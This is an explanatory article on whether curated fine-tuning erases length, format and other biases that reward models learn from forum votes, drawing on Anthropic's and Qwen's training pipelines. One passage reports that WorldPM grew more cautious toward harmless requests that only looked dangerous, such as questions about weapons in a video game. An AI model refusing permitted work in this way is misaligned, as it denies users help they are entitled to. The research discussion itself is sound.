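# Whether curated fine-tuning erases biases that preference models learn from forum votes

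## How preference models are trained on forum votes and then fine-tuned

A preference model, often called a reward model, is a language model that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single score, higher for responses that people prefer. Human judgement is slow and expensive, and training a chatbot requires judgements on far more responses than annotators could read, so developers train a model to predict a limited number of human judgements and use it to score the rest. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators rank a chatbot's outputs, the developers combine the rankings and fit a reward model to them, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot to produce outputs with higher scores. A simpler way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, in which the chatbot generates N answers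 and the system keeps the one with the highest score.

Either way, the preference model's quirks affect what the user sees. If it scores numbered lists above equally good paragraphs, the chatbot will use more of them.

Some developers first train the preference model on comparisons drawn from millions of votes and edits on public sites such as Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia. They then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of comparisons that annotators or an AI judge labelled under written guidelines. It is unclear whether this second stage erases the biases that the model learned in the first. No known study directly measures a bias learned from forum votes before and after curated fine-tuning, so most of the evidence is indirect or comes from analogous cases.

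### The three stages

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proposed the training sequence at Anthropic, an AI company. In ordinary language-model pretraining, the model first learns to predict the next word in a text. Anthropic used 400 billion tokens (word fragments) of web pages, books and code for this stage. Next comes preference-model pretraining (PMP), in which the network has an extra output layer that produces one number for each text and trains on millions of public comparisons. Preference fine-tuning comes last and uses thousands or tens of thousands of pairs.

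Developers add the middle stage, preference model pretraining (PMP), to save money. Curated pairs are expensive and forum votes are free, and Anthropic found that a model needs fewer curated pairs after PMP. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, applied the idea at a much larger scale, with 15 million forum pairs and models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

Each stage starts from the previous stage's weights so that the model keeps some of what it learned. *LRHP* (2024), which pretrains a reward model on selected comparisons before fine-tuning it on a few more, describes the aim as letting the model "inherit the same preferences". A developer who starts from forum votes wants the model to keep what it learned about good answers in general and lose whatever is peculiar to the forum, but nothing in the procedure separates the two.

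### Scores, probabilities and loss

In both PMP and fine-tuning the model sees two responses and a label that marks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, turns the two scores into a probability:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, which works out as

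$$L = \log\left(1 + e^{\,r_{\text{bad}} - r_{\text{good}}}\right)$$

If the better response scores 1 point more than the worse one, the model gives it a 0.73 probability of being preferred, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the better response scores 1 point less, the loss is 1.31. Training lowers the average loss by raising the scores of better responses relative to worse ones.

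The probability that the model assigns to one response being preferred over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding 10 to every score changes no probability, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of value. A bias must therefore appear as a gap between the scores of two responses.

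The model page for Qwen's *WorldPM-72B* gives an example in which the 72-billion-parameter model scores two responses to a user who wants tips on better sleep. One response, with three numbered tips and an encouraging closing line, scores 0.63. The other, a careless lower-case line that suggests going to bed earlier or taking some pills, scores −1.64. The gap of 2.27 corresponds to a probability of about 0.91 that the numbered tips are preferred. Almost anyone would agree that they are better, but that response is also longer and formatted as a list, so this example can't show how much of the gap comes from the advice and how much from its length and layout.

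### How votes become pairs

Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites where readers vote on answers and the asker may mark one as accepted. Askell and colleagues gave each answer a score of log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker had accepted it. An answer with a negative vote count got −1. For each question, they drew two answers with different scores and labelled the higher-scoring one as better.

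An accepted answer can score higher than an answer with more upvotes. For example, if neither answer has downvotes, an accepted answer with 6 upvotes scores 4, because log₂(1 + 6) is about 2.8, which rounds to 3, and acceptance adds 1. An unaccepted answer with 9 upvotes scores only 3, because log₂(1 + 9) is about 3.3. Rounding also removes some differences in votes. Every count from 5 to 10 upvotes rounds to 3, so two unaccepted answers with 5 and 10 upvotes tie and cannot form a pair.

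Wang and colleagues instead subtracted downvotes from upvotes and treated acceptance as one extra upvote. Under that rule the two answers above score 7 and 9, which reverses the label. The same votes can therefore train two models to prefer opposite answers, and the asker's opinion counts for much more in Anthropic's data than in Qwen's. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) notes weaknesses in both signals. Acceptance is one person's choice, which may come early or never, and readers can see the existing ranking when they vote.

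Wang and colleagues also kept pairs separated by a single vote. To test whether such small gaps hurt performance, they grouped pairs by the size of the vote gap and trained on each group. They concluded that the gap made no real difference, which holds for most of their benchmarks. But on RewardBench, a common test of reward models, training on the closest pairs scored 79.9, compared with 84.2 to 85.5 for the wider gaps.

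For Reddit, Askell and colleagues paired comment threads under the same post that were identical up to the last comment, and labelled the thread whose last comment had more upvotes as better. They excluded deleted comments and bots, and used only subreddits they judged to be high quality, including explainlikeimfive, AskHistorians and relationship_advice. The Wikipedia pairs come from edit histories rather than votes. When an editor reverted suspected vandalism, Anthropic paired the vandalised section with the restored one and labelled the restored one as better. Most of these pairs contrast sound text with vandalism, which is a much cruder difference than the one between two serious answers to a programming question.

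Stack Exchange supplied 5.8 million training pairs, Reddit 1.1 million and Wikipedia 1.4 million. Anthropic combined them all into a mixture that was about 70% Stack Exchange. In most of its experiments, it then replaced every ranked pair with two new ones, which doubled the total to about 16.6 million. One new pair taught the model to prefer the better text with the word "good" in front over the same text with "bad" in front, and the other taught the reverse for the worse text.

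Fine-tuning is much smaller in scale than PMP. Askell and colleagues ran PMP in batches of 512 pairs at a tenth of the learning rate used for language-model pretraining, and fine-tuning in batches of 32 at a hundredth. One pass over the doubled mixture therefore updates the weights about 32,000 times, while one pass over 5,000 curated pairs updates them about 160 times.

WorldPM's 15 million pairs come from Stack Exchange alone, so any forum preferences it learned came from that site. Wang and colleagues had first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three sites. The Stack Exchange version scored 84.4 on RewardBench, compared with 77.0 for Reddit and 69.0 for Quora, and they dropped Reddit and Quora. Later descriptions of the data tend to be less specific. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), which proposes a different way to pretrain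 reward models, describes the data as coming from public forums with diverse user communities.

### The curated comparisons

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned WorldPM on three public datasets.

HelpSteer2 is the smallest and most carefully made of these datasets. Several trained annotators rated each response under written guidelines, and their agreement was checked. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a family of reasoning models also trained on HelpSteer2, lists the five qualities they rated: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Wang and colleagues used only the helpfulness rating to decide which response was better. They count about 7,000 comparisons, while *Nemotron-Cascade* gives 10,000. The difference may come from pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, which would have no winner, but neither report discusses it.

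UltraFeedback has four responses to each question. Wang and colleagues drew two separate pairs from each set of four, which gave about 100,000 pairs, all labelled by an AI judge. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), which follows the same method, a GPT model scores each response for qualities such as instruction-following, truthfulness and helpfulness, and the researchers average the scores. Wang and colleagues list UltraFeedback among "human preference datasets", which is misleading here because the labels come from an AI. If fine-tuning on UltraFeedback removes the preferences a model learned from forum votes, it does so by moving the model towards another language model's ratings.

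The third set comes from RLHFlow, an open-source project, and its size is in doubt. Wang and colleagues write that it has about 800,000 pairs, and Qwen's model page repeats the figure, but the link in their paper leads to a dataset with "80K" in its name, a tenth of that number. They also don't say who labelled the pairs. The 800,000 figure is the developers' own and deserves some caution, especially in any argument that a large enough curated set erases the biases learned from forum votes.

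Before fine-tuning, the model was trained on 15 million forum pairs, roughly 2,000 for every pair in HelpSteer2 and 150 for every pair in UltraFeedback. For RLHFlow, the ratio is 19 or about 190, depending on which dataset size is right. Fine-tuning ran for at least two passes over each set, and Wang and colleagues kept the version with the lowest loss on held-out pairs from that set. This is a sensible stopping rule, but it selects for agreement with the curated labels on curated prompts and doesn't measure what the model does elsewhere.

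### Who has used a forum stage

Anthropic kept PMP for its next assistant. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that all its preference models went through the three stages. The PMP data came from the same three sites, and the relative learning rates were also the same. Alibaba's Qwen team adopted PMP for its first chat models in 2023. It described the data as a vast set of comparisons but did not say where they came from, so they may or may not include forum votes. *Everyone Deserves A Reward* (2023), an academic study of customised preferences, also used Anthropic's PMP loss, which adds to the ranking loss a term that trains the model to imitate the better text.

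PMP does not necessarily involve forum data. The *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024), on a chat model from the Chinese company 01.AI, describes PMP followed by fine-tuning on human feedback, and credits the approach to Anthropic and Qwen. The public datasets it cites for the PMP stage are UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and a bilingual set called DPO-En-Zh-20k. It does not mention forum votes. WorldPM uses two of these datasets for its curated second stage rather than for pretraining. Yi-Lightning can therefore provide evidence about two-stage training in general, but not about forum bias.

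WorldPM returned to training on forum votes in 2025 and is the largest documented case. Wang and colleagues put the model into Qwen's internal RLHF pipeline, where they fine-tuned it on in-house comparisons. Qwen recommends fine-tuning the model for each task. It released the 72-billion-parameter model together with three fine-tuned versions, one for each of the public sets, so anyone can compare the model before and after fine-tuning.

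Recent recipes mostly skip preference model pretraining (PMP) on forum votes. *Nemotron-Cascade* trains its reward model on 82,000 open and in-house pairs. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) draws about 109,000 pairs from four public preference sets, and *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training chat models, downloads a finished reward model from the Skywork series. None of them mentions a forum stage, and no model report from 2026 is known to describe one. This is weak evidence that the stage has been abandoned, because companies with closed models publish little about their reward models, and a downloaded reward model keeps the effects of all its earlier training. Forum votes remain in use. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) turns Reddit and Stack Exchange scores into preference pairs, but trains language models on them directly, without PMP.

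### What "erased" can mean

If the forum stage has taught a model to favour lists, a developer can measure the bias by rewriting a response as a list with the same content and subtracting the original's score from the rewrite's. A difference of 1 point means the model prefers the list with a probability of 0.73. If the developer repeats the test on some chat prompts after curated fine-tuning and gets 0, the bias may have been erased, but other states of the model could give the same result.

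Fine-tuning may remove the forum's influence entirely. The model would then treat lists, on every kind of prompt, exactly as it would have if it had never been trained on forum votes. This is the strong claim, and a test on one kind of prompt cannot establish it.

Fine-tuning may also leave the preference in place and only offset it. The model could learn from chat prompts to deduct a point for lists in chat, which would cancel the point it learned to add from forum votes and produce the measured 0. The deduction may not apply to legal questions or to languages missing from the curated set, and where it doesn't, the model would again add the full point for lists. The developer's validation data would not reveal this, because it resembles the fine-tuning data.

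The curated data may also favour lists, if the annotators or the AI judge preferred them. Suppose a preference model favours lists by 1 point both before and after fine-tuning. If a model trained without the forum stage also ends up at 1 point, the forum votes add nothing to the final bias. Users would get too many lists either way, but developers need to know the source of the bias, because dropping the forum stage would not reduce it.

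Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning cannot show whether the forum bias survived or fine-tuning replaced it with a similar one. Distinguishing the two requires a matched baseline, which is a second model with the same base, fine-tuning data and settings but no forum stage. Any difference in how the two models score the rewritten lists comes from the forum stage and is the inherited bias. The comparison must also include prompts unlike those in the curated set, to rule out a bias that fine-tuning has only hidden.

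## What forum votes and curated comparisons each reward

Curated fine-tuning can erase a bias learned from forum votes only if the curated comparisons reward different things. The best-documented differences are in length and formatting, because a program can measure these by counting words and list markers, without anyone judging the answer.

### Length and formatting in Stack Exchange votes

Stack Exchange readers slightly favour longer answers. Wang and colleagues found a weak positive correlation between length and upvotes across all the replies they had collected. They suggest that longer replies took more effort and so tend to be better. If they are right, part of the preference for length is a preference for quality, which developers would not want to erase.

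Many pairs go the other way. On the physics site, someone asked whether a planet that orbits a single star without spinning could have gravity. The answer with 4 upvotes says yes in one paragraph, because everything with mass has gravity. The answer with no upvotes spends several paragraphs on tides and on Pluto and its moon before it gets to gravity.

To measure how much their model relied on style, Wang and colleagues took Stack Exchange pairs that it had not trained on. They recorded which answer was longer, which had more Markdown (plain-text markup for lists, headings and bold type), which one readers preferred and which one the model preferred. They then calculated the phi coefficient, a correlation between two either-or variables:

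$$\phi = \frac{n_{11}n_{00} - n_{10}n_{01}}{\sqrt{n_{1\cdot}\,n_{0\cdot}\,n_{\cdot 1}\,n_{\cdot 0}}}$$

Each pair has an answer 0 and an answer 1. The count $n_{10}$, for example, is the number of pairs in which the model prefers answer 1 and answer 0 is longer. A dot in place of an index means a sum over both of its values. If the answers come in random order, the formula reduces to $\phi = 2a - 1$, where $a$ is the share of pairs in which the model picks the longer answer. A model that picks the longer answer 60% of the time has a $\phi$ of 0.2.

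The votes correlated with length and, less strongly, with Markdown. The model's predictions correlated with both more strongly than the votes did. The gap tended to shrink with more data and larger models but did not disappear.

Wang and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance on style by a model that has not yet learned enough. But any uncertain model would show some excess. If readers prefer the longer answer in 55% of pairs and a model can use only the answers' lengths, its best guess is always the longer one. This gives it a $\phi$ of 1, compared with 0.1 for the readers, even if it has estimated the odds perfectly. As it learns to tell good answers from bad, it relies on length less often. The excess still matters in practice because best-of-N sampling keeps the top-scoring response, so a slight preference for length decides the outcome whenever the model has no other basis for ranking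 the responses.

Early in training, the model picked the longer answer in 82% of the pairs where readers had preferred it, and in 43% of the pairs where they had preferred the shorter one. A model that went by length alone would pick the longer answer every time, so this one was already using other evidence. If readers preferred the longer answer in 55% of all pairs, as in the example above, the model would pick it in about 64%.

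With more training, accuracy on the first group stayed roughly level, while accuracy on the second rose by about the same amount each time the number of training pairs doubled. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model learns the majority pattern quickly and spends most of its training learning the exceptions. On this evidence, cutting the forum stage short produces a model with a stronger length bias.

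The trend also appeared when the preference model chose among chatbot responses. Wang and colleagues generated 256 responses to each prompt with a small chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and had the preference model pick one at various points in its forum training. Its picks became shorter as training went on, and the 72-billion-parameter preference model picked shorter responses than the 7-billion-parameter one.

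Whether that was an improvement depended on the judge. On Arena Hard, a benchmark whose AI judge is told to value concise answers, scores kept improving until about 10 million forum pairs. AlpacaEval's AI judge is told only to choose the output that is best from a human perspective. Its scores closely followed length, and the larger model did best after just 600,000 pairs. WorldPM's loss also rose on HelpSteer2's ratings for complexity and verbosity, both of which correlate with length.

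After training on 15 million pairs, WorldPM still picked the longer answer more often than Stack Exchange readers did, but it may lean towards short answers compared with many of the people and AI judges who label chatbot responses. The bias for fine-tuning to correct may therefore no longer be a preference for long answers.

### Differences between forums

Models trained on Reddit and Quora votes learn something else. The table shows the comparison that led Wang and colleagues to drop both sites. Each column is a 7-billion-parameter model trained on one source, and each figure is the percentage of test pairs that model got right. Guessing would score about 50.

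| Test | Stack Exchange | Mathematics Stack Exchange only | Reddit | Quora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes | 62.8 | 62.9 | 55.1 | 60.2 |
| Correct answers | 62.1 | 62.0 | 59.4 | 57.7 |
| RMB | 76.7 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 66.1 |
| RewardBench | 84.4 | 83.3 | 77.0 | 69.0 |
| RM-Bench | 72.5 | 75.0 | 60.7 | 60.9 |

Chatbot Arena is a website where users compare responses from two chatbots and vote for one. The "correct answers" row averages five tests in which one response is right and the other wrong. RMB relies mainly on labels from GPT-4, and RM-Bench includes responses with planted factual errors.

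The Reddit model predicts chatbot users' votes only slightly better than guessing, and it trails the Quora model on RMB too. But it beats the Quora model by 8 points on RewardBench. The two sites seem to reward different things, since the Reddit model should do worse on every test if Reddit votes were just a noisier version of Quora votes. However, the sites' subject matter also differs.

Within Stack Exchange, the topic of the training data hardly matters. A model trained only on mathematics questions did about as well on these general tests as one trained on the whole network, and models trained on Stack Overflow, the programming site, or on the 170 or so smaller sites came close. Wang and colleagues conclude that users of one forum community share consistent preferences whatever they are discussing. The similar scores are weaker evidence of shared taste than they appear, because models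 with similar averages can make different mistakes. What a model learns from votes on mathematical proofs does carry over to ordinary chat, however. This transfer makes the forum stage useful, but it could also carry a forum bias into a chatbot.

### Jokes, anecdotes and caution

To find out what else voters reward, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, compared Reddit votes with several sets of labels on chatbot responses. They excluded mathematics, coding and other questions with objectively correct answers. Rather than choosing features in advance, they used a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks a numerical representation of text into separate features, to find how paired responses tended to differ. A language model described each feature in words. They then estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of winning, holding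 length constant.

On Reddit, concise, direct advice raised a reply's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Offering anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance raised it by 10 points, informal language or slang by 7, and a joke in place of advice by 3. Brief replies with no substance were 12 points less likely to win.

Movva and colleagues then checked some of these features in other datasets. Voters on Reddit and Chatbot Arena favoured flippant jokes, but annotators for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of annotated comparisons, disfavoured them. Chatbot Arena voters also favoured an informal tone, which annotators for PRISM, a set of conversations about values and contested issues, disliked more than any other feature in the comparison. Reddit voters favoured responses that took a critical stance and stressed harmful consequences, while annotators for Community Alignment, another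 dataset about values, disfavoured them.

Chatbot Arena's users were rating chatbots and often sided with Reddit, so the contrast is not simply between forums and chatbots. It may have more to do with the difference between members of the public, who vote as they like, and annotators recruited for the task. The kind of text also matters, because Reddit pairs contain comments by people and the others contain chatbot responses, and a joke may not mean the same thing in both. These results are direct evidence of what voters reward, but only indirect evidence of what a preference model would learn from their votes.

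*Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) examines votes on r/AskAcademia, a Reddit community where people ask about university life. Voters there gave priority to whether a reply answered the question. When eight language models had to write replies of varying quality, the supposedly better ones differed from the rest more in length than in anything else. At least in this community, the models had a stronger bias towards length than the voters did.

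Language models also seem to favor explicit reasoning more than forum voters do. For *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) collected 1.17 million answers from Reddit, Quora and Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. Raw vote counts depend on how many people saw an answer and when, so they compared each answer only with others to the same question. A language model scored the answers for explicit reasoning, emotional appeal and memorable expression. Answers with more votes tended to score higher for emotion and expression and slightly lower for explicit reasoning. When language models tried to write popular answers, they added claims, evidence and step-by-step justification.

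In the same study, four language models ranked real answers by popularity. The average correlation between their rankings and the votes ranged from −0.13 for ChatGPT to 0.18 for Claude, where 0 means no relation. AI judges also label some curated sets, including UltraFeedback. If those judges have similar preferences, fine-tuning on their labels would pull a model away from the preferences of Reddit and Quora voters, though not necessarily towards those of people in general. When 100 annotators compared AI-written answers with matched forum answers, they preferred the AI-written answer in 60% of 134 comparisons, even though they usually thought the forum answer sounded more human. People who choose between two answers side by side may want something different from people who are browsing a forum.

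Some forum preferences are hard to put into words. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* covers 42 prediction tasks, including upvotes on Reddit jokes and short stories and on Mathematics Stack Exchange answers. For each task, the researchers trained one model on labeled texts and built a second predictor from programs and written criteria. The difference in accuracy shows how much of the preference the written criteria miss.

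Written criteria missed a larger share of the predictable preference in community votes than in decisions by gatekeepers, such as journal reviewers, or selections by experts, such as prize juries. This gap also tended to widen as more people took part in the judgement. In mathematics, written criteria missed 8% to 26% of the predictable preference, depending on the task. Across creative writing, humour and peer review, they missed 15% to 39%, although the paper also describes humour as highly articulable.

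Annotation guidelines can only cover qualities that their writers can name, so preferences that nobody can describe are the hardest to correct deliberately. Some are worth keeping. When the researchers had people examine the gaps, the texts behind them tended to be novel, clearly written and surprising.

Wang and colleagues infer that WorldPM also became more cautious during its forum training, because its loss rose in the later stages on harmless requests that only looked dangerous, such as questions about weapons in a video game. On harmful requests, its loss fell and then levelled off. On RMB's harmlessness test, which mixes the two kinds of request, the loss fell for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, levelled off for the 7-billion-parameter model and rose for the largest.

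Wang and colleagues suggest that an innocent question about a game could still give someone knowledge that works on real weapons. That might justify some caution, but it does not explain how a model would learn it from Stack Exchange votes. People on Stack Exchange rarely write chatbot-style refusals, so voters probably had few chances to reward one. The caution could be a side effect of the growing preference for short responses, since refusals are usually short, but no experiment has tested this. Among Chatbot Arena users, by contrast, Movva and colleagues found that refusing a request cut a response's chance of winning by 31 points.

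### Biases in the curated comparisons

Curated comparisons have their own biases, and they vary with who supplied the labels. Wang and colleagues tested three kinds of label with style control, a correction that adds differences in style to the preference model's scores:

$$R = \alpha D + \beta^{\top} Z$$

$D$ is the difference between the two responses' scores. $Z$ holds the differences in length and in the number of lists, headings and bold passages, each scaled by the total for the pair. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are chosen to fit the labels as closely as possible. If the labels reward length more than the scores do, $\beta$ accounts for the gap and the loss falls.

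The correction made almost no difference on HelpSteer2's expert labels, but it made a considerable difference on votes from Chatbot Arena and on GPT-4's labels in RMB. On both, the effect grew with model size and forum training, as WorldPM itself came to rely less on style. The HelpSteer2 result is encouraging, but it doesn't prove the annotators ignored style, because the scores in $D$ already contain the model's own preference for length. A correction near zero means only that the labels and the scores give style similar weight.

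In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) counted lists and bold type directly. The table gives the percentage of preferred responses that contain each, then the percentage of rejected responses that do.

| Dataset | Who judged | Lists: preferred / rejected | Bold: preferred / rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users | 38.8 / 31.7 | 7.6 / 4.5 |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 61.7 / 50.0 | 42.8 / 16.8 |
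| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 34.5 / 27.9 | 3.2 / 2.6 |

UltraFeedback has a much smaller gap for bold type than AlpacaEval, although GPT-4 judged both. *From Lists to Emojis* offers the plausible explanation that UltraFeedback's judge rated specific qualities rather than overall preference. Layout is less relevant to a rating for truthfulness, for example, than to one for overall preference.

These counts can't separate format from quality, because better responses may contain more lists. The same researchers therefore compared responses that had a given feature with copies that had only that feature removed. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold type 89.5% of the time and the version with a list about 76% of the time.

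The RLHFlow fine-tuning set, the largest "curated" dataset that Wang and colleagues used, may itself contain forum votes. A related collection of 700,000 pairs from the same project includes Stanford Human Preferences, whose labels come from Reddit votes. If the fine-tuning set has a similar composition, training on it would partly repeat the forum stage.

Human annotators also have preferences that could mislead a model. In Community Alignment, writing in prose instead of lists lowered a response's chance of winning by 48 points, although Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of the annotators preferred paragraphs. Mentioning environmental sustainability lowered it by 34 points, even though three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-wing. When the researchers read the pairs, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question.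 For example, one user wanted outfits for a formal event and got advice on renting clothes to help the environment. A preference model could learn from such pairs to give environmental advice a lower score even when someone asks for it. In HH-RLHF, expressing uncertainty lowered a response's chance of winning by 14 points, which could teach a model to reward overconfidence.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, traced such patterns from training data to finished reward models. They examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork's collection, which combines HelpSteer2 with several other sets. A response was preferred 65.5% of the time when it alone in its pair had a structured format, such as a list, and 54.4% of the time when it alone contained jargon.

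They then tested four reward models trained on the collection. For each of five features (length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness), they used a language model to rewrite responses to have more of the feature while changing as little else as possible. They collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. The paper calls the features nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences than of people's, but the correlations also have opposite signs, meaning that people slightly disliked the features the models rewarded.

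The reward models preferred the more structured version, with lists, about 90% of the time. They differed from people on only about 15% of these pairs, so a strong preference for lists is not necessarily an error. On jargon and vagueness, however, the models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time.

A reward model can learn a format bias from very little data. *From Lists to Emojis* started with at most 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback and deleted every example that contained the format being tested. It then added a small number of pairs in which only the preferred response had the format, and trained a reward model based on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Without any added pairs, the model preferred responses with lists 51% of the time. This rose to 71.5% when the added pairs made up 0.14% of the data (about 100 pairs at most), and to 77.5% at 0.7% (about 500 pairs).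 For bold type, the same 0.7% raised the figure from 57.5% to 88%.

The added pairs were unusually effective because nothing else in the data contradicted them. Real curated sets are less consistent, so this experiment is only an analogy for them. Still, even a set as small as HelpSteer2 could contain enough consistent examples to create a new format bias during fine-tuning.

### The dispute over noise in forum votes

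Some of what looks like forum users' taste might be random error. Wang and colleagues first assumed that forum votes were noisy and tried to clean them with an existing reward model, Qwen-2.5-72B-RM. They dropped every pair in which the model scored the less popular answer higher.

Cleaning improved the Quora data much more than the Stack Exchange data. A model trained on the Quora data rose from 69.0 to 85.4 on RewardBench after cleaning, and from 60.9 to 74.4 on RM-Bench. On Stack Exchange, the same method raised the RewardBench score only from 84.4 to 84.9 and slightly lowered the RMB score. With a larger sample of 2 million Stack Exchange pairs, filtering with a second reward model worked no better than filtering with the first, and using both together added little.

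Wang and colleagues then trained models on the Stack Exchange pairs the filter had rejected. These models scored between 16% and 20% on RewardBench, far below chance. Reversing their choices would have given scores of 80% to 84%, close to the 84% to 86% scored by models trained on the pairs the filter had kept. Wang and colleagues conclude that the rejected pairs contain as much information as the others but point in the opposite direction. They argue that developers should treat such conflicts as real human preferences, because filtering trains the model to copy the reward model's preferences.

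When a developer filters forum votes with a reward model, every remaining pair has the label that the model would have given it. Filtering may therefore remove some of the forum's biases but add the reward model's.

However, the results do not show that the rejected votes reflect real preferences. If each vote were decided by a coin toss, the filter would still keep the pairs where the coin agreed with the reward model and reject the rest. A model trained on the kept pairs would learn the reward model's preferences, and a model trained on the rejected pairs would learn the reverse. The reward model's sorting would produce the mirror image even though the votes contained no preferences.

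The Quora results also suggest that not every vote is worth learning from. Filtering the votes raised accuracy from 57.7% to 62.9% on questions with known answers, where correctness doesn't depend on taste. Some of the rejected votes must have led the model away from correct answers, either because readers voted carelessly or because they sincerely liked a wrong answer, so a developer may want to remove even sincere votes.

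Nor does the small effect of filtering on Stack Exchange prove that its votes are clean. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is flipped at random, a true preference probability $p$ becomes

$$p' = \varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,p$$

If 80% of readers prefer an answer and one label in five is flipped at random, the answer still wins 68% of comparisons. As long as fewer than half the labels are flipped, the preferred answer stays ahead, and a model with enough data can learn the right order. Random flips shrink the gaps between scores but do not favour lists, jokes or any other feature, so they cannot create a bias for fine-tuning to erase.

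Models' ability to predict new votes is better evidence that the votes contain real regularities. WorldPM became steadily more accurate on unseen pairs in which readers preferred the shorter answer, which could not happen if those votes were random. Movva and colleagues also found Reddit votes easier to predict than labels from Chatbot Arena, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF or PRISM. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a fine-tuned reward model scored 0.83 on Reddit and 0.72 to 0.79 on the others.

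Votes can be predictable without being independent judgements. The existing ranking may sway readers, and an answer posted early has more time to collect votes. If quick answers tend to share a style, a model could learn to reward that style even though readers never cared about it.

One way to settle the question is to show the rejected Stack Exchange pairs to new readers from the same site, in random order and without vote counts. If these readers also preferred the answers that the reward model scored lower, the original votes would reflect a real preference. If they split evenly or preferred the higher-scored answers, the original result would have come from chance or from how the site displays answers.

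## Why fine-tuning can leave an earlier bias in place: the theory

Fine-tuning changes a preference model only through the differences between the two responses in each curated pair. If the forum stage taught the model to favour long responses, and the two responses in every curated pair are equally long, nothing in the fine-tuning data counteracts that preference. A model with only two features shows this precisely.

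### A preference model with two features

Suppose that each answer has a correctness $x_1$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and a length $x_2$, measured in units of, say, 100 words. The preference model's score is a weighted sum:

$$r = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

Suppose also that the forum stage leaves the weights at (0.5, 1.0). A correct answer then scores half a point more than a wrong one, and each extra unit of length adds one point. These numbers are invented, but Askell and colleagues did suspect that training on ranked forum pairs alone tends to teach "trivial" features such as length.

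Let $d$ be the better answer's features minus the worse answer's, and let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the correct label. One step of gradient descent on the Bradley–Terry loss changes the weights as follows:

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(1 - p)\,d$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. The factor $(1 - p)$ measures how wrong the model was about the pair, and $d$ determines which weights change. If both answers have the same value for a feature, that feature's entry in $d$ is zero and its weight doesn't change.

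In a real preference model, the last layer computes the score as a weighted sum of the features that the rest of the network produces. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) showed in *When Distance Distracts* that the size of this layer's gradient is exactly $(1 - p)$ times the distance between the two responses' features. They derived an upper limit of the same form for the layers below.

Nearly identical responses therefore teach the model little, even when it ranks them wrongly. When Xie and colleagues compared pairs on which a model was equally wrong, the gradient grew with the distance between the responses. On RewardBench, the reasoning pairs, which may differ by a single logical error, had the smallest gradients. A developer who edits responses by hand to isolate one bias also produces close pairs, and in a mixed dataset, pairs with larger differences could outweigh them during training.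 Giving close pairs more weight in the loss improved results on the reasoning questions by over 5%.

### Matched lengths and counterexamples

The table shows the two weights during fine-tuning on three kinds of curated data, with a learning rate of 1. Each cell gives the correctness weight, then the length weight. In the last column, the correct answer is one unit shorter in half the pairs and one unit longer in the other half, and each step averages over both halves.

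| Steps | Equal lengths | Correct answer always shorter | Correct answer shorter or longer equally often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50, 1.00 | 0.50, 1.00 | 0.50, 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.88, 1.00 | 1.12, 0.38 | 0.90, 0.78 |
| 2 | 1.17, 1.00 | 1.44, 0.06 | 1.22, 0.62 |
| 3 | 1.41, 1.00 | 1.64, −0.14 | 1.46, 0.51 |
| 10 | 2.36, 1.00 | 2.25, −0.75 | 2.41, 0.22 |

When the two answers in each curated pair are equally long, $d = (1, 0)$, so the length weight stays at 1.0 throughout fine-tuning. The correctness weight reaches 3 after about 20 steps, and the model then gives the right label a probability of 0.95 on curated pairs. But if a correct answer is four units shorter than a wrong one, the difference in score is still 3 − 4 = −1, and the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.27.

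Fine-tuning has still helped, because that answer's probability was only 0.03 beforehand. But it has changed nothing where two answers are equally correct. The model still prefers an answer that is one unit longer with probability 0.73, as it did after the forum stage.

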